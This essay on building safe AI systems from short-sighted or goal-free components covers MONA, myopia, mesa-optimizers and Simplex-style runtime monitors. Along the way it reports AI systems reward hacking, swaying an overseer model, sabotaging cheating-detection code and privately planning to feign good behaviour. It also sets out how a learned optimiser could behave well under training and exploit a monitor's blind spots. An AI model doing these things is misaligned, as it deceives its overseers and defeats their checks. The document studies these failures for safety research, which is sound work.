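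MONA also worked when training started from an agent that always blocked the camera. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces, and that the other results weren't due only to which strategies the agents happened to try. An experiment with two agents bidding against each other in auctions was inconclusive, because ordinary training didn't produce the lasting collusion that Farquhar and colleagues expected, which left nothing for MONA to prevent.

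### The overseer has to supply the foresight

If the overseer's approval equals the true long-run value of each action, MONA finds the best policy. If it equals the value of the action when an expert takes over afterwards, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Both cases use value as a reward, which left a far-sighted agent stuck halfway in Marklund and colleagues' example. This is safe in MONA because the agent looks only one step ahead. A designer who later lengthens the agent's horizon therefore can't simply keep giving the same approval at every step.

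Real overseers are less accurate. Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval in Camera Dropbox and varied how many steps ahead the agent looked. With noisier approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task reliably, but looking further ahead made it hack more often. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good results without hacking. The safe horizon was longer when the agent needed more boxes to block the camera. But outside a toy problem, nobody knows how many steps the shortest hack takes, so the designer has to err toward a short horizon.

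Approval also has to be independent of results. In another version of the loan test, the researchers had a separate, unchanging copy of the model make decisions from the summaries, and scored each summary by how well the copy did. The agent soon learned to sway the copy with its tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. Better forecasters may not help. If the overseer relied on a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality and predict a high score, and the overseer would unknowingly reward the trick. Approval is safest when overseers ask whether an action would help them finish the job themselves, but then the agent can't use any plan they couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better for overseers to judge how useful the action would be if the agent carried on.

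Rewarding every step is not enough to make a method similar to MONA. *EIBench* (2026), which trains language models to respond to people's emotions, rewards each reply by the change in a simulated user's emotional state. This makes it easier to assign credit, but the reward depends on the reply's effect on the user, which MONA's approval is supposed to leave out.

Heath replaced the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with a learned overseer, made from one model that predicted intended behaviour and another that predicted hacking. The best agent never hacked, but it did the task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to hack. It is therefore still unclear whether a learned overseer can be good enough.

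### What one-step training misses

MONA doesn't address a hack that takes only one step. In the programming test, the agent could still have written a program that listed the expected answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports a similar problem in conversations with simulated patients. The score from the reward model kept rising during training, while performance on a separate test improved and then fell. One trick the model learned was to stack several questions in a single reply. This had also happened when the researchers trained on one reply at a time, so a shorter horizon wouldn't have removed it.

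Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately, provided it is too small to do unacceptable harm. Writing a whole program is too large a step if nobody can check whole programs.

MONA also rules out good plans that the overseer can't follow. In a 2016 game of Go, the program AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A human overseer would probably not have approved it. Rejecting it would have had no benefit, because the rules of Go define winning exactly and leave no flaw in the reward to exploit. When a task's reward is flawed, rejecting plans that the overseer can't follow can also help, because some of them may be hacks rather than brilliant plans.

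In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time. They preferred to watch for reward hacking and correct it, except where even a rare hidden failure would be intolerable. They reasoned that the systems were weak and the stakes low, so their advice becomes less convincing as models improve.

### What makes a component short-sighted?

Training a model on short-term rewards doesn't ensure that it ignores the future. Language models learn by predicting one small piece of text at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay that the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger co-wrote, distinguishes myopic training from myopic thinking. A model that ignores later rewards should have little reason to deceive its trainers, because deception usually means giving something up now for a later gain. But the essay argues that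 deception could arise anyway. Farquhar and colleagues likewise accept that a model with a settled "character" might carry out hacks its training never rewarded.

The property that designers want is also hard to define. In another essay in the *Partial Agency* series, Demski considers how much weight each decision gives to each reward. In the strictest kind of myopia, each decision counts only its own reward. More broadly, Demski suggests calling a component myopic if its decisions at different times give different weights to the same rewards.

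An agent that halves a reward's weight for each day of delay isn't myopic in this broader sense, because on both Monday and Tuesday it counts Thursday's reward half as much as Wednesday's. A strictly myopic agent counts only the current day's reward, so on Wednesday it will reject any sacrifice that helps only on Thursday, and on Thursday it will prefer to have made it.

Even strict myopia allows self-fulfilling forecasts. The forecaster that published 0% or 100% for the bank lowered its penalty on that forecast without considering later ones. Demski therefore considered a looser definition, under which a myopic component refuses some trades that would raise its total score, such as losing 1 point now to gain 10 later. This definition can cover the bank example, but it describes only what the component fails to do.

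Hubinger answered that a safe component's objective should concern only its output, not the output's effects. Demski worried that any goal about the world can be rewritten as a goal about outputs by scoring each output on its expected results. For example, "Choose the route with the highest expected profit" is formally a rule about routes. The distinction still seems useful in practice, since whether a translation is right doesn't depend on what its reader does next, but nobody in the discussion made it precise.

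*Myopia Mythology* argues that even far-sighted agents need short-sighted parts to model the world, which gives designers a reason to keep looking for a definition of myopia.

### Tasks that are separate only on paper

Short-sighted rewards can fail to produce short-sighted behaviour even in a very simple learner. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a game that an agent plays against its own previous move.

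| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current move, but it lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperation stands for any behavior that sacrifices present performance to make later tasks easier, such as changing what users like so that their clicks become more predictable. Training gave future rewards no weight, so the agents were supposed to defect.

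With a basic learning method, the agents defected. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the reward hadn't changed. This happened even when selection took place after every move and was based only on the latest reward. An agent that usually cooperates probably cooperated on its previous move, so it now receives about 0, while a habitual defector receives about −0.5. Selection therefore favours the cooperator, though either agent would gain by defecting on the current move.

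The problem can arise without selection between agents. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates each action's reward from experience. An agent that usually cooperates mostly gets the reward of 0 that follows earlier cooperation, while one that usually defects mostly gets −0.5, so cooperation can look as good as defection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

These results support Demski's account of when forecasters learn to manipulate. If each learner has its own copy of the world, it benefits from its own earlier influence. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, moves the learners between copies so that a different learner benefits. In the simple tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the basic method, except in some cases with small populations, where cooperation still reached 20%.

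Context swapping didn't work in a simulated news service. In the simulation, users became more interested in the topics of articles they were shown, and they came back less often if they disliked what they saw. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and shifted the mix of users faster. Some change would have happened under any training method in this simulation, so the experiment shows only that the choice of method can increase it. A team that retrains a component every week and keeps whichever version has the best figures is selecting in a similar way, even if each version's reward covers only a single click.

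### Many bounded services or one general agent?

Drexler proposed building advanced AI almost entirely from bounded parts called *services*. Sotala (2020) defines a service as an AI system that does a particular task within fixed limits on its time, its resources and what it produces. In Drexler's main example, a superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but each job would begin with one text and end with another. Other services would design, test and improve services, so the collection could become able to do almost anything without containing an agent that pursues a long-term goal.

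Drexler argues that strong optimization would make components safer if each one's objective covers a limited task and penalizes side effects and the use of computing power. Optimizing for such an objective should strip out planning and knowledge that the task doesn't need, just as optimizing a car for racing removes everything that doesn't add speed, including the room to carry a busload of passengers.

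The process of improving a system also needs limits. Drexler wants developers to pool experience from many deployed systems, which is efficient but resembles the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. If developers kept the versions of a translator that people used most over a year, they could select for one that made its users dependent on it. Drexler proposes treating development as another bounded task, with a fixed objective and budget. That would work only if the objective left out long-run effects on users, and a company would be tempted to include them.

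The usual objection is that integrated agents will outcompete services. Someone who wants more money would value an agent that could earn it in any way it found, with hardly any supervision, and a catalogue of services doesn't offer that. Drexler replies that any technology able to build such an agent could more easily build services first. Markets and battlefields may reward handing over fast tactical decisions to AI, but strategic decisions are slower and more important, and people can take an AI's advice on them without giving it control. This is persuasive for a decision about whether to open a factory, but less so for the thousands of small decisions a firm makes every day, where checking each piece of advice would cancel most of the savings from using the AI.

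The agents of 2026 partly support both views. *EIBench* describes how developers now train general language models to use tools and act over many steps, often with a reward only at the end. Such models are closer to the integrated agent than to the translator. But large jobs still get divided, and Kimi K2.5's orchestrator works much like a coordinating service.

Drexler's expectation that optimization would remove unneeded abilities has held up less well, because one general model can translate, write code and plan. A sub-agent that only looks up prices may run on a model that could also plan a business. The rest of the system then has to limit the sub-agent by restricting its tools, information and time.

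## Can a system work with components that have no objective?

A thermostat compares the room's temperature with a set value and turns the heating on or off. It doesn't weigh one plan against another, so it will never look for ways around restrictions, as a sub-agent with restricted tools might. Under *modular control*, most components are like thermostats in that they only follow rules or correct errors. The designer works out what they will do together and is responsible for the result.

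*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a useful test for whether a component has an objective. It counts a system as an optimizer only if the system searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching. By the same test, a thermostat has no objective, although it serves a purpose.

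### Parts that can mostly ignore each other

Whether simple rules are enough depends on how strongly the components affect each other. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagines a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and only thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. To add some figures, suppose a temperature difference halves every ten minutes between cubicles in the same room, but every day between rooms. After two hours, a 10-degree difference has shrunk to about 0.002 degrees between cubicles but is still about 9.4 degrees between rooms.

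Simon calls such a system *nearly decomposable* because its subsystems affect each other only weakly. Each subsystem behaves almost independently in the short run and depends on the others only in aggregate over the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to track long-run temperatures across a building. A rule for heating one room can therefore ignore the cubicles next door, because it corrects errors in that room's temperature long before much heat arrives from elsewhere.

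Very few of the systems that can be described mathematically have this property, but Simon thought it common in nature and offered a parable to explain why. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, make watches with 1,000 parts. Whenever a customer phones, the unfinished piece on the bench falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. Hora must complete 111 assemblies of ten pieces, which takes 1,110 steps compared with Tempus's 1,000.

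If the chance of a call at each step is p, the average number of steps it takes to get through n in a row is

[(1 − p)<sup>−n</sup> − 1]/p.

With a 1% chance of a call at each step, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch and Hora about 1,170, so Tempus takes roughly 2,000 times as long. Simon estimated 4,000 times, because he counted five steps for each of Hora's attempts, although nine in ten attempts complete all ten steps. Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often calls interrupt the work. With one call per 1,000 steps, Tempus takes only about 1.5 times as long, and with no calls Tempus is slightly faster.

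Simon concluded that complex things made of stable parts are the ones that have had time to evolve. He applied the same idea to solving problems. A safe with ten dials of 100 settings each takes about 50 billion billion attempts to open by trial and error. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, it takes about 500.

The click helps so much because it doesn't depend on the other dials. The two robots that had to meet at site B had no such signal, since B was the right choice only if the other robot went there too. Simon also noticed an exception in the economy, where consumers have strong links to most industries at once. A shared budget or machine can link a firm's departments in the same way, which makes simple local rules less likely to be enough.

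### A robot built in layers

Robot builders in the 1980s usually divided the work into a chain that ran from sensing through mapping and planning to motor control. The robot couldn't run at all until every link existed, and a change to one link often forced changes to its neighbours. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided the work by behaviour instead:

1. Level 0 avoids contact with objects. One module treats everything the sonar detects as a force pushing the robot away, and adds up the forces. Another turns the robot away if the total is large. A third sends a stop signal whenever something is straight ahead, whether or not the robot is moving.
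2. Level 1 makes the robot wander. One module picks a new heading every ten seconds or so, and another bends that heading away from obstacles, using the forces from level 0.
3. Level 2 explores. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, this level blocks the wandering, looks for a long open corridor, and sends headings towards it through level 1's obstacle-avoiding module.

Brooks debugged each level before adding the next and didn't change it afterward. A higher level can *suppress* a signal going into a lower module by replacing it with another signal, or *inhibit* a signal coming out by blocking it for a set time. If the higher level doesn't produce anything in time, the lower level's commands get through and the robot still behaves sensibly. The modules are very simple machines with no shared memory or central controller, and messages between them are often lost.

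The robot wandered around a laboratory and a computer room for several hours without hitting anything, although Brooks admits that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow. Two people could herd it through doors. Sometimes a sonar error gave it a destination behind a wall. The pull of the destination then roughly cancelled the push from the wall, and the robot stopped. No module could identify the problem, but the idle timer in level 2 eventually started a search for another corridor.

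This is good evidence that fairly useful behaviour doesn't require a component that has that behaviour as its objective. But Brooks had listed eight levels, up to planning changes to the world and reasoning about how objects behave, and had built only two and part of a third. It is much harder to see how a fixed rule would handle the top levels, where the robot has to compare possible futures.

### A simple controller that can take over

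Brooks tested the lowest level but didn't prove that it would prevent collisions. The *Simplex architecture* allows such a proof, even when the system's main component is too complicated to verify.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, remove or change any. They then check whether each item in its output is in order with the next, which takes only 999 comparisons for 1,000 items. If the output is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, which takes up to 499,500 comparisons. The result is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

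Steering a vehicle is harder because nobody can quickly check whether a command is the right one, but the monitor only has to check whether a simple backup controller could still recover after the command. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes between two sets of states. The *constraint set* contains every state that currently breaks no rule. The *safe set* contains only those from which the backup can keep obeying the rules forever. A car moving at 100 miles an hour toward a wall two feet away is in the constraint set but not in the safe set.

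Suppose a warehouse robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared. At speed v it needs v²/2 metres to stop, so at distance d from a wall it is in the safe set if v² ≤ 2d. It is now 5 metres from the wall, moving at 3 metres per second, and its main controller, a neural network, commands it to speed up at 1 metre per second squared. By the monitor's next check half a second later, the robot would be moving at 3.5 metres per second and would need 6.1 metres to stop, with only 3.4 metres left, so the monitor has to hand control to the brakes now.

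The proof that this works is short:

1. The robot starts in the safe set.
2. At each check, the monitor allows the main controller's command only if the robot would keep clear of the wall until the next check and would then still be in the safe set.
3. Otherwise the backup brakes, which keeps the robot in the safe set by definition.

So the robot never leaves the safe set, no matter how many checks there are. The proof holds for any main controller, including a neural network, a person or a random number generator.

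But the proof depends on a model of the robot and its surroundings. On a wet floor where the brakes are only half as strong, a robot 8 metres from the wall at 4 metres per second would need 16 metres to stop, although the monitor would count it as barely safe. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee is invalid when the real system differs significantly from its model. A designer can calculate the safe set for the worst brakes instead, but then the speed limit 8 metres from the wall drops from 4 to 2.8 metres per second, even on dry floors. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that relying only on a controller that minimises cost can be unsafe in the real world, even if engineers have formally verified it, when they have misjudged the errors in their model.

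Sha also requires proof that faults in the complex component can't corrupt the simple one, that the simple one runs on time, and that it still works under every fault the designers have allowed for. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, isolated a neural network from the safety software by running them in separate virtual machines on one chip. They tested the design on a rotating pendulum and a small rover.

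Some aircraft already use versions of this design. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated main controller and a simpler one based on control laws from the 747. When the main controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range where the simpler one could keep it stable. Hobbs and colleagues also describe a system on F-16 fighters that prevents crashes into the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

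The F-16 system's designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, which is the system's purpose. One pilot thought a single false alarm would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The designers therefore wanted it to act only with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. The system has no objective of its own to weigh against the pilot's mission, so people had to weigh preventing collisions against the mission in advance.

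The backup also determines how much freedom the main controller has, because a weak backup can recover from fewer states. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives the main controller more freedom by switching between several backups. The system stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

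*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same kind of protection for vehicles and robots that use large AI models, because such models are so hard to verify directly. This seems right for machines that can stop or circle safely. It is less clear what the backup would be for an AI that gives medical advice, because staying silent can also harm a patient and no sensor measures whether advice is bad.

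### A heater and a cooler in one room

Components without goals can still work against each other. Suppose a heater runs whenever a room is below 21 degrees, and a cooler runs whenever it is above 20. Between 20 and 21 degrees, both run.

Suppose the heater adds 2 kilowatts of heat, the cooler removes 2 kilowatts, and the room loses half a kilowatt through its walls on a cold day. With both running, the room cools to 20 degrees, and the cooler then switches on and off to keep it there. The room never reaches 21 degrees, so the heater never stops. It supplies four times the heat the room needs, and the cooler removes the rest. Each device follows its rule and the room is comfortable, so the energy bill may be the only sign of the waste.

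The table compares this arrangement with three possible repairs.

| Arrangement | Average heating | Average cooling | Room settles near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater set to 21, cooler to 20 | 2 kW | 1.5 kW | 20° |
| Same settings, but the cooler can't run while the heater is on | 1.25 kW | 0.75 kW | 21° |
| Heater set to 20, cooler to 21 | 0.5 kW | 0 | 20° |
| Both set to 20.5, with output in proportion to the error | 0.5 kW | 0 | 20.45° |

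Giving the heater *priority* stops the two from running together, but they still take turns undoing each other's work, because the cooler starts as soon as the room passes 21 degrees and the heater stops. The priority has to last for a while after the heater stops, just as Brooks's higher levels block lower ones for a fixed period. If the cooler had to wait an hour, then on a cold day the heater would come on again first and the cooler would never run.

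Swapping the settings creates a *dead band* between 20 and 21 degrees, where neither device acts. This is the simplest repair, but it lets the temperature drift by a degree. A *shared set point* holds the temperature more closely, but only because each device does less as the error shrinks. In the last row, each device runs at 10 kilowatts per degree of error, up to the 2-kilowatt maximum. If the devices could only be fully on or fully off, they would alternate around 20.5 degrees just as wastefully as in the second row.

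A main controller and its backup can fall into the same pattern. If the monitor returns control as soon as the robot is barely safe, the main controller may immediately cause another takeover. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable, and Hobbs and colleagues mention wear on the machinery. One remedy is to require a larger safety margin for returning control than for taking it away. The F-16 system, for example, keeps control until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground.

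None of these repairs requires either device to have a comfortable room or a low bill as its objective. But someone has to notice that the two rules overlap, and that gets harder as more rules are added. Twenty devices have 190 pairs to check, and some conflicts involve three or more devices.

### When training finds the rule

A designer can check rules for overlaps only if somebody knows what they are, and nobody writes the rules of a neural network. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs score well, and the component is whatever procedure produces those outputs.

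Hubinger and colleagues point out that training is a search, and that for some tasks it may find a network that also searches. They call this network a *mesa-optimizer*, meaning a learned optimiser. The programmers choose the training objective, but not the objective the network uses to compare plans, which can be anything that led to good scores in training.

In their example, an agent learns to find the door in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that aims for doors and one that aims for red things get the same scores, so no amount of this training can distinguish them. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, the second agent will navigate the maze skilfully but go to a red object instead of the door.

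Hubinger and colleagues also compare training with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. People ended up with other aims, and some choose not to have children. This shows that a search can produce optimisers whose objectives differ from the one it selected for, though Hubinger and colleagues don't expect the comparison to hold up under close inspection. In 2019, they were sure that existing systems didn't produce dangerous learned optimisers, and they said that the conditions that produce learned optimisers were very poorly understood.

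MIRI's essay on subsystem alignment gives a reason to expect a learned optimiser to have a different objective from the search that found it. An optimiser that repeated the whole original search would save no work, so it has to aim at something easier. If the outer search is for a way to make pizza, the optimiser it finds may aim at kneading dough. This is the same dilemma as the stair-builder and the house, except that nobody chose the optimiser's objective.

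According to the essay, a powerful search for components without goals may still favour ones that plan, because planning works. Training may therefore produce a component with an objective even when the designers wanted one without.

However, the agent in the maze example doesn't need to be a learned optimiser, because the simple rule "move towards red" would also take it to the wrong place. An experiment in which an agent goes to the wrong place therefore isn't enough to show that a component has an objective. If something blocked the agent's usual path, the simple rule might leave it pressed against the obstacle, like Brooks's robot at the wall, while an optimiser would look for another way to the red object.

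### Why passing tests isn't proof

MIRI's essay argues that even thorough testing can't, alone, rule out a hidden objective in a component. It gives an extreme case in which we want a program that prints only 1s, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and we can run the program but can't understand its code.

Some programs print 1s for a long time and then a 0. Let BB(L) be the longest time that any program of length L takes to print its first 0, excluding programs that never print one. To be certain that an arbitrary program of that length will never print a 0, we would have to watch it print BB(L) 1s. BB(L) is a form of the *Busy Beaver function*, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so there can be no general way to calculate when to stop watching.

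Averaging over programs doesn't help, even if all but one are easy to judge. The number of programs grows only exponentially with L, so BB(L) divided by that number still outgrows every computable function. Favouring fast programs doesn't help much either, because a slightly longer program can run far longer before it prints the 0.

This result concerns certainty in the worst case, and engineers usually accept less than that. If a component passes 3,000 independent tests that resemble real use, a designer can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Also, a network produced by ordinary training is not an arbitrary program, and researchers can partly examine its internals.

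The statistical argument fails if the component behaves differently outside tests. A learned optimiser that recognised that it was being trained might perform well to avoid being changed, then pursue its own objective afterwards. Designers could try to confuse it by staging many fake deployments during training. MIRI's essay predicts that this would work poorly, because training is good at reducing average error, but these errors would be rare and would happen where they did the most damage.

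### An inner objective or a bad habit?

Some of the clearest evidence of search inside a trained network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error. They could read its planned routes for the boxes from its internal activity, and changing that activity changed what the network did. The network also solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move. Nobody had programmed it to plan, so this supports the first half of Hubinger and colleagues' argument. But its plans served the objective it was trained on, solving the puzzle.

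In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published evidence of wider misbehaviour in a language model, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave the model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a test program early so that it reported success. They then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded.

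When the researchers asked the model to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses included private reasoning about pretending to be well behaved. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

In another experiment in the paper, the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated almost every time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. An objective such as getting high scores by any means could explain the sabotage, since a weaker detector would make cheating easier later, but learning to seek reward can't explain this drop, because the rewards were the same in both versions. A better explanation is that the model had learned to associate forbidden cheating with being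 a badly behaved AI in general, and that permission weakened the association.

Vaid's experiments on copied cheating also suggest that the surroundings matter a great deal. The habit often lasted within a conversation, but in the large networks it vanished on the second problem. If the agents had a lasting objective of passing tests, the cheating should have carried over, unless they had noticed that someone might be watching.

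There is good evidence that trained components can plan, and that bad habits learned on some tasks can spread well beyond them. There is much weaker evidence that a component has planned towards a lasting objective that conflicts with its training. A more direct test would close the loophole a model has learned to use, keep the suspected goal achievable, and check whether the model finds an unfamiliar way to achieve it. If it did so repeatedly and in different settings, that would be hard to explain as habit.

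For the warehouse robot, the answer may not matter much. The proof that it can't hit the wall covers every possible main controller, including a learned optimiser with a terrible objective. The monitor doesn't have to be as capable as the controller, so this design is more robust to relative scale than one in which a component uses judgement to check another's plans. But the proof only rules out hitting the wall, so a learned optimiser could keep to the speed limit and still stack boxes across a fire exit. If its objective favoured a crash, it could also look for a wet patch that the monitor's model left out.
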